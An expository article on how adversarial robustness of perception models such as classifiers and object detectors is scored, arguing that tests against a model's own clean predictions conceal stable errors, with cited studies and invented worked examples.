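# Scoring adversarial robustness against a model's own clean predictions

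## How perception models are attacked and how robustness is scored

A perception model is a program, usually a neural network, that turns camera images into a description of a scene, such as what kind of object a picture shows, where the cars and pedestrians are, which pixels belong to the road, or how each part of the view moves between frames. Deliberate changes to the image can make these models fail. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, count traffic sign recognition, vehicle detection and lane segmentation among the driving tasks at risk. A robustness test applies such changes and compares the model's output with a reference, the answer the tester treats as correct. The reference may come from people who annotated the image, or the tester may use the model's own output on the untouched image and check whether the attack alters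 it.

The two kinds of reference can lead to opposite conclusions. In an invented example, a street image shows a parked car and a pedestrian stepping off the curb. The detector, a model that draws a box around each object it finds, boxes the car but misses the pedestrian, both before and after an attacker alters the image. Scored against its own output on the original image, the detector gets 100% because it kept everything it had found. Scored against a human label that lists both road users, it gets one of two before and after the attack, and the vehicle relying on it might hit the pedestrian it missed. A wrong clean prediction that an attack leaves in place is a stable error. A test that uses the model's own output as the reference cannot detect stable errors, and the distortion grows with the number of mistakes the model makes on ordinary images.

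### What the attacker may change

The clean input is the image as recorded, and the perturbed input is the same image after an attack or a corruption. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) specifies an attacker by goal, capability and knowledge. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong answer, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and weights, while a black-box attacker may have only its outputs, sometimes with probabilities and sometimes just the winning class.

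Capability usually means a limit on the size of the change. Write x for the clean image as a list of pixel values and x′ for the perturbed one. The attacker must then keep

‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε,

where ε is the perturbation budget and p names the way of measuring size. Under the ℓ∞ norm the size is the largest change to any single value. Under the ℓ2 norm it is the square root of the summed squared changes, so the attacker can spend the budget heavily on a few pixels or thinly on many. A common ℓ∞ budget for small images is 8/255: with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, no value may move by more than 8 of the 255 brightness steps. A robustness score means little without its budget. Dong and colleagues found that one defense could beat another at one budget and lose to it at a different one, which is why they plot accuracy against the budget instead of reporting a single point.

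The fast gradient sign method is the simplest attack under an ℓ∞ budget. The attacker computes how the model's loss (its numerical measure of error) changes with each pixel value, then moves every value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇g(x)), where g is the loss. Projected gradient descent, which Yan and Yin call the de facto effective attack of this family, takes many smaller steps and brings the image back within the budget whenever the total change exceeds it.

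Random corruptions such as sensor noise are not chosen to raise the loss, so they typically change it much less than an attack of the same amplitude, as the following idealized derivation shows. To first order, the sign step raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. If every value instead moves up or down by ε at random, the expected change in loss is zero, and the typical size of the change is ε times the square root of the sum of the squared gradients. A color image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If all the gradients are equally large, the attack changes the loss √3,072, or about 55, times as much as typical noise of the same amplitude. A model can therefore perform well under noise but very badly under an attack that changes no pixel by more than the noise did.

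A corruption test estimates a model's average behavior, while an attack searches for the worst case and may not find it. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs for which the model's prediction is correct and stays correct under every allowed perturbation. Accuracy under any one attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might have caused more errors.

Some attacks do not try to keep changes small. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, replaced part of the picture with a conspicuous printed pattern. They optimized one pattern over many images, with random positions, scales and rotations, so that it would work in new scenes. In their demonstration, a classifier labeled a tabletop with a banana on it "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put a sticker of the pattern on the table, the classifier labeled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.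 The budget for a patch limits its area and position but not the pixel values inside it.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hiding attacks, which make an object vanish from the detector's output, from appearing attacks, which make the detector report an object that is not there. The best-known hiding patch, from *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019), is a printed square of about 40 cm that a person holds in front of the body.

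*REAP* (2022) describes the usual physical test as printing the patch, placing it on an object and filming it. *REAP* itself instead inserts the patch digitally into real driving images. Both methods need a control, because anything held in front of a person also covers part of the person. Thys and colleagues used a patch of random noise as the control in their digital test. The detector kept 87.14% of its person detections with the noise patch and 26.46% with the best optimized patch, so most of the loss came from the pattern, not the covering. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) adds a blank black screen as a second control in a physical test with life-sized cardboard figures.

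### The measures

A classifier's accuracy is the share of images whose predicted class matches the reference. In Dong and colleagues' benchmark, a normally trained network reaches 92.6% accuracy on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, so it classifies 9,260 correctly.

In object detection, a predicted box counts as a match when its intersection over union (IoU) with the reference box meets a threshold, commonly 0.5. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Suppose a pedestrian's reference box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6 and the predicted box counts as a match. If the box is 20 pixels too far to the right, the IoU drops to 2,000/6,000, or 0.33, and it does not count.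 Mu (2024), in *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection*, describes the 0.5 threshold as 50% intersection with the true box. That description is too loose, because the second predicted box covers half of the true box and still falls below the threshold.

After matching, precision is the share of predicted boxes that match an object in the reference, and recall is the share of reference objects that the detector found. If an image contains four pedestrians and the detector returns three boxes, two of them correct, precision is 2/3 and recall is 2/4.

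Both numbers depend on how confident the detector must be before a box counts. Average precision (AP) removes the need to choose that threshold. The tester sorts the boxes from most to least confident and records the precision at each correct box. AP is the area under the resulting curve of precision against recall. If the three boxes above come in the order correct, false, correct, the precision is 1 at the first correct box and 2/3 at the second. The two pedestrians the detector never finds contribute zero, so AP is (1 + 2/3 + 0 + 0)/4, or about 0.42. Mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over object classes. Attacks lower these scores substantially on real detectors. Zheng and colleagues tested eleven undefended detectors against hiding patches and measured an average person AP of 30.74% at an IoU threshold of 0.5, with individual detectors ranging from 4.56% to 65.14%.

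Segmentation models assign a class to every pixel, so their IoU counts pixels instead of box areas. For a given class, IoU = TP/(TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of pixels correctly assigned to the class, FP the number wrongly assigned to it, and FN the number of its pixels that the model missed. Zheng and colleagues use this formula for masks that mark where a patch is, and they compute it in two ways that can give very different scores. If true positives make up 9,000 of the 10,000 pixels counted for a large region in one image and 10 of the 100 counted for a small region in another, pooling the pixels gives an IoU of 0.89, while averaging the two images' scores gives 0.5. A distant pedestrian is a small region, so missing that person may barely lower a pooled score.

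Optical flow is the apparent motion of each pixel between two frames. The usual error measure for flow predictions is endpoint error (EPE), the distance between the predicted and reference motion vectors, averaged over pixels. If a point moved 10 pixels to the right and the model predicts 7 to the right and 4 down, the error at that point is √(3² + 4²) = 5 pixels. Lower EPE is better, but a prediction counts as right or wrong only if the tester sets a tolerance.

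All of these formulas compare a prediction with a reference, and they can be computed with any reference. The standard choice is a human label. For example, *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks, defines the damage to a segmentation model as lost overlap with the ground-truth masks. Thys and colleagues use the same kind of formula, but their reference is the detector's own boxes predicted on clean images. Their clean recall is therefore 100% by construction, as they note in a parenthesis. Readers can't tell which reference was used from a table that lists only "recall" or "AP".

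### Two senses of "pseudo-label"

A pseudo-label is a label produced by a model, but most of the literature uses the word for a training method. Lee (2013) introduced it to deep learning in *Pseudo-Label*, where a network predicts the most probable class for an unlabeled image and then trains on that class as if it were true. On a set of handwritten digits with 600 labeled and many more unlabeled, the method reduced test error from 8.57% to 5.03%. Kage, Rothenberger and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision*, likewise define pseudo-labeling as a way to supply supervision while a model learns. They also warn of confirmation bias, in which training reinforces predictions that were wrong at the start.

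In robustness scoring, a pseudo-label is the tested model's own output on the clean input, used as the reference. It is not used for training, so no model weights change. Lee, who trained a network on pseudo-labels, could find out whether they had helped or hurt because he measured the finished network against the true labels of a test set. He also gave the pseudo-labels a weight that started at zero and rose slowly, so that poor early guesses did little harm. When pseudo-labels replace the test labels themselves, every guess counts in full from the start, and there are no true labels to show which guesses are wrong.

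### Why testers use the model's own output

Researchers score a model against its own clean predictions mostly because their footage has no labels. Thys and colleagues point out that any video or image collection will serve once the detector supplies the boxes, including recordings from the place an attacker has in mind. Labeling video by hand also takes a long time. Mu evaluates a defense on 100 dashcam videos and a patched copy of each, a total of 240,000 frames and 133 minutes of driving. Without the copies, there are 120,000 frames, and drawing their boxes would take more than 330 hours at an assumed ten seconds per frame. Mu reports mAP on this set without explaining where the boxes for every frame came from.

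The same problem is harder to handle in photographs of physical patches. For *APRICOT* (2019), a collection of such photographs, annotators outlined the patches but not the everyday objects around them. The researchers therefore could not check whether a detection at a patch was caused by the patch or by a real object behind it, such as a bench. As a rule of thumb, they discarded any predicted box more than twice the size of the patch.

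A recording of the same scene without the patch gives a cleaner comparison. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) divides the detector's average objectness score (its confidence that an object is present) for a car with the patch by the average without it. If a car's score falls from 0.9 to 0.3, for example, the ratio is 0.33. This method gives the attacker no credit for mistakes the detector was already making, but it also gives a perfect ratio of 1 if the car barely registered even without the patch and scored 0.2 both times.

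Kage and colleagues call annotation laborious, and often prohibitively expensive when it requires experts. Human labels are even more expensive for dense outputs, which need an answer at every pixel. An annotator can make a segmentation mask by tracing outlines, but the mask for a two-megapixel frame still holds two million class assignments. Tracing doesn't help with optical flow, because nobody can look at two frames of wet asphalt and write down how far each point moved to a fraction of a pixel. Getting the model's own clean output takes only one more run of the model.

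The remaining reason for using clean predictions is that an attacker may have no human labels. An outsider who can only send images to a system and read its outputs needs some reference to push the output away from, and the clean output is available. This is a reasonable model of a realistic attacker, but it concerns the reference used for the attack, not the one used for scoring. A tester who has human labels can let the attack push the output away from the clean prediction and still score the result against the labels.

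## Three definitions of a successful attack

A tester who chooses between human labels and pseudo-labels also chooses what counts as a successful attack. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in the literature into three kinds. Write h for the model and c for the truth, so that h(x) is the model's answer on the clean input x and c(x) is the correct answer. With x′ for the perturbed input, an attack succeeds under

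- **prediction change** if h(x′) ≠ h(x),
- **corrupted instance** if h(x′) ≠ c(x),
- **error region** if h(x′) ≠ c(x′).

Pseudo-label scoring uses the prediction-change definition, whose formula does not include the truth c, so nobody has to know it. Scoring with human labels usually uses the corrupted-instance definition, because the annotators labeled the clean image and the tester reuses their label for the attacked one. The error-region definition requires someone to judge what the attacked image now shows. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, say that this definition is typically not measurable for that reason. They also observe that measures of robustness around a single input usually rely on prediction change, while adversarial accuracy over a whole dataset relies on corrupted instance. "Robustness" can therefore refer to different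 quantities in different papers.

### When the definitions agree

Two conditions together make the three definitions equivalent. If the model classifies the clean input correctly, then h(x) = c(x), and prediction change and corrupted instance are the same test. If the perturbation doesn't change the true label, then c(x′) = c(x), and corrupted instance and error region are the same test. Diochnos and colleagues call these conditions initial correctness and truth proximity, and stress that neither holds in general.

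The table applies the definitions to a hypothetical stop sign. In the last two rows, the perturbation is so large that the sign actually becomes a speed-limit sign.

| Case | Truth, before → after | Model, before → after | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, then wrong | stop → stop | stop → yield | success | success | success |
| Wrong and unchanged | stop → stop | yield → yield | no | success | success |
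| Wrong, then right | stop → stop | yield → stop | success | no | no |
| Object changes, model keeps its answer | stop → speed limit | stop → stop | no | no | success |
| Object changes, model follows | stop → speed limit | stop → speed limit | success | success | no |

All three definitions agree only in the top row. The "wrong and unchanged" row is a stable error, like the missed pedestrian in the earlier street scene. Wang and colleagues describe the extreme case of a network that always gives the same wrong answer and is therefore perfectly robust by a prediction-change measure.

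When the model goes from wrong to right, prediction change counts the correction as a successful attack. The "no" under the other two definitions in that row applies only to this x′. A worst-case score covers every perturbation within the budget, including no perturbation, so if the model is already wrong on the clean image, an attacker succeeds under those definitions by leaving the image unchanged. With a budget of zero, the risk under corrupted instance and error region equals the model's ordinary error rate, while the risk under prediction change is zero.

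A tester can ensure initial correctness by dropping the inputs that the model gets wrong. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an ordinary adversarial example this way, requiring that the model classify the original input correctly and then only that its prediction change. But the tester needs human labels to find the correctly classified inputs, and a tester who has those labels doesn't need pseudo-labels.

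Truth proximity is harder to enforce. If h and c are the same function, no perturbation can produce an error, so the error-region risk is zero. But Diochnos and colleagues note that when truth proximity fails, the other two definitions can still assign this perfect model a high risk, because its answer changes whenever the truth does.

### The fooling rate

A well-known use of prediction change in image classification, under another name, is in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016). Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues looked for a single faint pattern that would disrupt a classifier on almost any photograph. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time. If the current pattern doesn't change the model's answer, the algorithm adds the smallest extra change that reaches the boundary of a different answer, then brings the pattern back within a size limit. They computed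 patterns on 10,000 training images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and tested them on 50,000 others. Across six networks, the patterns changed the predicted label on 77.8% to 93.7% of images without moving any pixel value by more than 10 brightness steps.

The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes when the perturbation is added. *Universal adversarial perturbations* describes its results as misclassification, but its formula compares the new label only with the old one. A later survey, *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), has the same mismatch. It defines the perturbation as one that makes a network misclassify, then defines the fooling rate as the proportion of images with f(x) ≠ f(x + δ), where f is the network and δ the perturbation.

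We can roughly estimate the gap for VGG-19, the network with the 77.8% fooling rate. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) lists a clean error rate of 28.7% for a VGG-19 on the same test images. If the two copies of the network were equally accurate, the model was right on 71.3% of the clean images. The pattern left the answer unchanged on 22.2% of the images, and those answers could have been anywhere from all correct to all incorrect. Between 49.1% and 71.3% of the images therefore went from right to wrong, which is less than the reported fooling rate.

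Some of the difference could even come from corrected predictions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that a universal pattern pushes most images toward a few dominant labels. If an image belongs to one of those classes and the model had misclassified it, the pattern may correct the model's mistake, but the image still counts as fooled because the prediction changed.

The fooling rate can also improve while the model gets worse, because it does not include the model's error rate. When the same researchers trained a network further on a mixture of clean and perturbed images, its fooling rate fell from 93.7% to 76.2%, but they reported in a footnote that its error rate on the test images rose slightly.

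### When the attack changes the object

Human labels of clean images fix the problem of initial errors, but they can become wrong if the perturbation changes what the image shows. Diochnos and colleagues constructed a simple case where this matters a great deal. Each input is a string of 100 bits, and the correct answer is "yes" only if every bit in some fixed subset is 1. The learning algorithm starts with the rule that all 100 bits must be 1 and drops a bit from the rule whenever that bit is 0 in a "yes" example.

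Suppose the true rule involves 20 bits. The correct answer for a random string is then "yes" about once in a million, so a training set of 7,232 strings almost never contains such a string, and the model still requires all 100 bits to be 1. It outputs "no" for nearly every string and is right more than 99.99% of the time. To change its output, an attacker has to turn every 0 into a 1, about 50 flips on average. But turning only the 0s among the 20 relevant bits into 1s, about 10 flips, changes the correct answer to "yes" while the model still outputs "no". The model's robustness is therefore about 50 flips under prediction change and corrupted instance, and about 10 under error region. Because the model is correct on almost every original string, nearly all of this gap comes from the change in the correct answer.

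Jacobsen and colleagues call an input like this, where the right answer changes but the model's answer doesn't, an invariance-based adversarial example. They produced such images with an invertible network, which can be run backwards from its internal values to the image. They took the values that determine the class from one picture, combined them with all the remaining values from a second picture, and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second picture, yet the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as it gave the first. The network was reasonably accurate for its time, with a clean error rate of 29.5%. A related attack on a conventional network had the same effect.

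Those images were not limited by a perturbation budget, so they do not show that the problem arises in an ordinary robustness test. Tramèr and colleagues set a budget for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. An automatic procedure looked for the closest image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and altered the original toward it. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand in an image editor under the same limit. Forty people then classified the altered digits, mixed with untouched ones. At least 70% of the raters agreed on a new digit for 37% of the automatic alterations and 88% of the handmade ones.

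The researchers gave the altered images to a model with a proof that, for 87% of the test digits, no change within this budget could move its prediction away from the original label. On the 100 automatic alterations, the model's predictions matched the original labels 96% of the time but the raters' new labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade ones, they matched the raters' labels 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it concerns whether h(x′) matches c(x), and in many of these images people no longer saw c(x).

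Training for robustness can make this failure more common, because a model trained to keep its answer everywhere within the budget also keeps it when an alteration turns one digit into another. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reported that classifiers trained to resist small perturbations were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended ones. In the digit study, at a budget of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with the raters on 33% of the automatic alterations that had changed the raters' answers. A network trained to resist attacks of that size agreed on none. Only about a fifth of the automatic alterations at that budget changed people's answers, so the sample is small. But Tramèr and colleagues also found this pattern when they trained a series of networks with increasing budgets. Networks trained with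 larger budgets agreed with people less often.

A budget of 0.4 is very large, and the obvious remedy is to reduce it, but the right size depends on the image. Tramèr and colleagues point out that in any dataset with small objects, a perturbation with a small ℓ2 norm can cover one up. A budget that leaves a nearby truck recognizable could erase a distant pedestrian. They also prove that a distance measure that always ranks images with the same true label as closer than images with different labels would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. Anyone with such a measure could classify a new image correctly by copying the label of its nearest labeled neighbor.

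### What people see in the attacked images

The common budget of 8/255 is far stricter than 0.4, so clean labels should be more likely to still apply after an attack. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) checked whether they do on CIFAR-10. The paper's best model was right on 93.68% of the clean test images and on 73.71% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks. The attacked model therefore failed to give the original label on 2,629 of the 10,000 images.

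Three members of the research team classified all 2,629 attacked images and marked their confidence in each answer as low or high. They classified the clean version of each image after the attacked one. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, classified only the attacked images. The human raters' average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones, and each person's accuracy fell by at least 21%. GPT-4 gave the original label for 44.12% of the attacked images.

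The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, or about 284 images, most raters chose the same label as the model instead of the original. The researchers call these images deceptive because the attack had added a recognizable object of another class. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

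Here the outdated label makes the model look worse than it is. If the majority of raters defines the truth, the model's answer on a deceptive image is correct under the error-region definition but a failure under the corrupted-instance definition. In the digit study, the outdated label made the model look better than it was, because the model was scored as correct when it ignored a real change. A tester therefore can't correct for changed objects by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

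Leaving out the invalid images raises the model's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. The researchers also estimate that people would score 90.46% on the full attacked test set. This is an upper bound because it assumes that people would get all of the remaining 7,371 images right, although they were never shown those images.

The study used only three raters, all from one team, and the proportion of invalid images may differ for other models. The attack targeted an unusually robust network, and earlier work that Bartoldson and colleagues cite found that attacks on robust networks are more likely to fool people too. The 2,629 failures also include images that the model misclassified before any attack. Its clean accuracy implies 632 such errors, which count as failures in a worst-case score, so about a quarter of the failures probably had nothing to do with the attack. Still, the study shows that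 the error region can be measured by having people label the attacked images.

For a vehicle, the answer also depends on whether "the truth" refers to the picture or to the street. If an attacker alters only the camera's data until a pedestrian is unrecognizable, the pedestrian is still on the road, and the clean label remains the one that matters for safety. The model's error is more excusable if a person would also miss the pedestrian in that data, but it is just as dangerous. If someone replaces a stop sign with a speed-limit sign, the street has changed, and the old label is wrong. The choice is less clear in optical flow, where researchers disagree about the true motion in an altered frame.

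### Attacks that leave the truth untouched

One way to avoid the problem is to count only perturbations that cannot have changed the correct answer. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2026) analyzes this approach for linear classifiers. Such a classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the products and answers "yes" if the total, called the score, is positive. The correct answer is determined by another linear rule, which has its own weights. An attack is consistent if it changes the model's answer without changing the score under the true rule.

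To leave the true score alone, the attacker must move at right angles to the true weights. Write w for the model's weights and w⊥ for the part of w at right angles to the true ones. With an ℓ2 budget of ε, a consistent attack on x exists if and only if

ε‖w⊥‖₂ ≥ |w · x|,

where w · x is the model's score. An attacker without the restriction needs only ε‖w‖₂ ≥ |w · x|. If the model's weights point in the same direction as the true ones, w⊥ is zero and no consistent attack exists, however large the budget. The perfect model that looked vulnerable under prediction change is now safe, as it should be.

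An invented example with two input values shows how strict the definition is. The true weights are (1, 0), so only the first value matters. The model's weights are (0.8, 0.6), and the input is (1, 0), which gives a model score of 0.8. An unrestricted attacker can bring that score to zero with a budget of 0.8 by moving the input to (0.36, −0.48). A consistent attacker may change only the second value, so it needs a budget of 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33. The unrestricted attack also leaves the right answer unchanged, because the true score is still positive. It is inconsistent only because the true score dropped from 1 to 0.36. The error rate under consistent attacks is therefore a lower bound on the error rate under all label-preserving attacks, and the usual robust error is an upper bound. Vilucchio and colleagues also define a version that excludes inputs the model got wrong before any attack.

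Even under this strict definition, if inputs are random and the model's weights only partly match the true ones, the probability that a consistent attack of fixed size exists approaches one as the number of input values grows. This vulnerability is a real defect of the model, because the attack doesn't change the correct answer. However, the calculation requires the true score, and nobody has a formula for that score in street photographs.

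## What agreement with the clean prediction measures

On street photographs, a tester usually has to assume that a perturbation within the budget does not change the correct answer. Under that assumption, how an image counts in a worst-case test depends on whether the model's clean prediction is right and whether any allowed perturbation changes that prediction. These two conditions divide the test images into four groups.

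| Clean prediction | No perturbation changes it | Some perturbation changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | a | b |
| Wrong | c | d |

Clean accuracy is A = a + b. Stability, which a test against pseudo-labels measures, is S = a + c. Robust accuracy is R = a, because a wrong clean prediction counts as a failure even if some perturbation would correct it. The central result follows by subtraction:

S − R = c = P(wrong and stable).

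Stability is therefore never lower than robust accuracy, and the difference between them is the rate of stable errors.

Papers give S and R different names. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, call S "robustness" and R "astuteness", and argue that astuteness is the better metric when accuracy also matters. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) uses the same two terms and also defines accuracy. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) treats astuteness and robust accuracy as the same thing. So a figure reported as "80% robustness" may or may not require the predictions to be correct.

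The difference between S and R is largest at a budget of zero, where every error is a stable error. As the budget grows, images can leave the stable groups but not join them, so c can only shrink. A model with 80% clean accuracy will therefore score close to 100% against its own predictions if the perturbations are small enough, while its robust accuracy can't exceed 80%.

Proofs of robustness have the same limitation as attacks. A certifier is a program that tries to prove that no perturbation within the budget changes a model's prediction at a given input. *Is Certifying ℓₚ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defines it as taking only the input and answering yes or no, so it can certify a wrong prediction just as well as a right one. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) reports that, in practice, evaluations check both that the prediction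 is consistent around the clean image and that it is correct on the clean image. This requires only one label per image, however many perturbations the certificate covers.

### Natural error, boundary error and the constant classifier

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide failures in a different way. Their robust error is 1 − R. They split it into natural error, the share of clean images that the model gets wrong, and boundary error, the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for an allowed perturbation to cross it:

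robust error = natural error + boundary error.

They prove this for two classes, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) gives the same split for any number of classes. In terms of the four groups, natural error is c + d and boundary error is b. The failure rate of a pseudo-label test is 1 − S = b + d, so it includes all of the boundary error but only the unstable part of the natural error.

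Zhang and colleagues illustrate the conflict between the two kinds of error with a toy problem. Each input is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct answer alternates between negative and positive in stripes of width ε, which is also the attacker's budget. One classifier follows the stripes exactly. Its natural error is 0, but the attacker can move every input across a boundary, so its boundary error and robust error are both 1. The other, the all-one classifier, outputs "positive" for every input. It is wrong half the time, but it has no boundary to cross, so its boundary error is 0 and its robust error is 1/2. Scored against their own clean predictions, the accurate classifier would get 0% and the all-one classifier 100%.

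The accurate classifier is scored unfairly, because it changes its answer only when the true label changes. But the all-one classifier would be perfectly stable on any data, because it ignores its input. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri point out that only a constant classifier could be robust at every possible input, so they count only inputs drawn from the data. Useful models can meet this requirement, but the constant classifier still gets a perfect score.

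The same problem arises in training. Zhang and colleagues used their split to design a training method called TRADES, whose objective has two terms. The first penalizes disagreement with the labels, and the second penalizes disagreement between the outputs on the clean image and on a perturbed copy, which is the comparison a pseudo-label test makes. TRADES reached a robust accuracy of about 57%, while an earlier review of defenses had found none above about 47%. In the striped example, however, putting more and more weight on the second term leads to the all-one classifier, because only the first term penalizes it.

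The second term also covers images the model gets wrong, so it pushes the model to keep its wrong answers as well as its right ones. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* derives a bound on the boundary error that multiplies each image's instability by the probability the model gives to the true label, so an image the model gets badly wrong contributes very little.

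A constant classifier can exploit some scores that do use labels. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image, takes the majority vote and uses it to calculate a radius within which the answer provably cannot change. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) proves that a classifier that always outputs the most common class can exceed any chosen average radius, given enough noisy copies. On images of that class, every copy gets the same vote, so the certified radius keeps growing with the number of copies. The growth is very slow. By the formula in the proof, with a noise level of 0.5 and 99.9% confidence, the radius is about 1.9 for 100,000 copies and only 2.4 for 10 million. Robust accuracy at a fixed budget doesn't have this flaw because it can't exceed clean accuracy, which for a constant classifier is 10% on a test set with ten equally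 common classes.

### How far accuracy and stability determine robust accuracy

A tester may know a model's clean accuracy from a labeled test set and its stability from unlabeled footage. If both sets contain the same kind of images, the two numbers limit what R can be. R is the overlap between the images the model gets right and the images on which it is stable. This overlap can't be larger than either set, and if the two shares add up to more than 1, the excess has to be overlap. Therefore

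max(0, A + S − 1) ≤ R ≤ min(A, S).

R can be anywhere in this range. It is lowest when as many errors as possible are stable, and highest when as few as possible are. The width of the range is the smallest of A, 1 − A, S and 1 − S, so it never exceeds the model's error rate. For a classifier that is right on 99% of clean images, S overstates R by at most one percentage point, so scoring it against its own predictions does little harm. If A and S are both 50%, R could be anything from 0% to 50%.

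The following invented test compares two models on the same 1,000 images.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right and stable | 630 | 480 |
| Right and unstable | 270 | 120 |
| Wrong and stable | 30 | 320 |
| Wrong and unstable | 70 | 80 |
| Clean accuracy A | 90% | 60% |
| Stability S | 66% | 80% |
| Robust accuracy R | 63% | 48% |
| Retention R/A | 70% | 80% |
| Range of R given A and S | 56–66% | 40–60% |

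Model 2 scores 14 points higher on stability but 15 points lower on robust accuracy, because 320 of its 800 unchanged predictions are wrong. Model 2 also scores higher on retention, the share of initially correct predictions that stay correct, because retention excludes the 400 images that the model got wrong before any attack.

Knowing both A and S would not have shown which model is better, because the two ranges for R overlap. Suppose model 1's stable predictions included all 100 of its errors and 560 of its correct predictions. Its accuracy would still be 90% and its stability 66%, but its robust accuracy would be 56%. Suppose also that model 2's stable predictions included all 600 of its correct predictions and 200 of its errors. Its accuracy would still be 60% and its stability 80%, but its robust accuracy would be 60%, making it the better model. To distinguish these cases, the tester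 has to find out how many of the stable predictions are wrong, which requires labels for at least a sample of them.

### Whether wrong predictions are less stable

Model 1 also shows that stability can understate retention, since its S of 66% is below its R/A of 70%. Write w for the share of wrong predictions that are stable. Then

S = A · (R/A) + (1 − A) · w,

so S is an average of retention and w, weighted by how many predictions are right and wrong. For model 1, w is 30%, and S = 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 30% = 66%. For model 2, w is 80%, the same as its retention, so S and R/A coincide. Whenever wrong predictions are less stable than right ones, S falls below retention while remaining at or above robust accuracy.

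Experiments on small networks suggest that wrong predictions are usually less stable than correct ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, measured the distance within which a network's answer provably doesn't change, using 100 correctly classified and 100 misclassified images per network. On a network that read handwritten digits with 98.62% accuracy, the proven ℓ∞ distance was below 0.01 for 75% of the misclassified images but only 3% of the correctly classified ones.

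If those rates hold for the whole test set, at a budget of 0.01 retention is 97%, provable stability is about 96.0% and provable robust accuracy is about 95.7%. The budget is tiny and the samples are small. The verification method is conservative, so some images below the threshold may be stable. But Liu and colleagues could calculate exact distances for a smaller network, and the correctly classified images again had much larger distances than the misclassified ones.

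*Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) also found that misclassified images tend to lie significantly closer to the decision boundary than correctly classified ones. A possible explanation is that the loss function penalizes wrong answers, so each round of training pushes the boundary toward the images the network still gets wrong. Once the boundary passes an image, the prediction is correct but at first still easy to change, which is one reason some correct predictions are unstable too.

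Liu and colleagues propose using this pattern in a running system, which would reject any input whose prediction is unstable. The accuracy on the inputs it accepts is R/S. With the rates above, accuracy on the digits would rise from 98.62% to about 99.6%. In the invented test, model 1 would be right on 630 of the 660 images it accepted, or 95%, but model 2 would be right on only 480 of 800, or 60%, which is no better than without the check. Stability is a useful sign of correctness only if the model's errors are less stable than its correct predictions, and somebody has to check that against labels before relying on it.

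An ordinary classifier under a strong attack may have no stable errors. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, looked for small perturbations that turn wrong predictions into right ones. They used CIFAR-10 and the common budget of 8/255. A normally trained VGG-16 network classified 92.90% of the clean test images correctly. Its accuracy was 100.00% with helpful perturbations and 0.00% with harmful ones. A helpful perturbation existed for every image the network had got wrong, so none of its errors was stable. S and R are then both zero. With an undefended classifier and an attack this strong, it makes no difference whether the tester uses labels or clean predictions.

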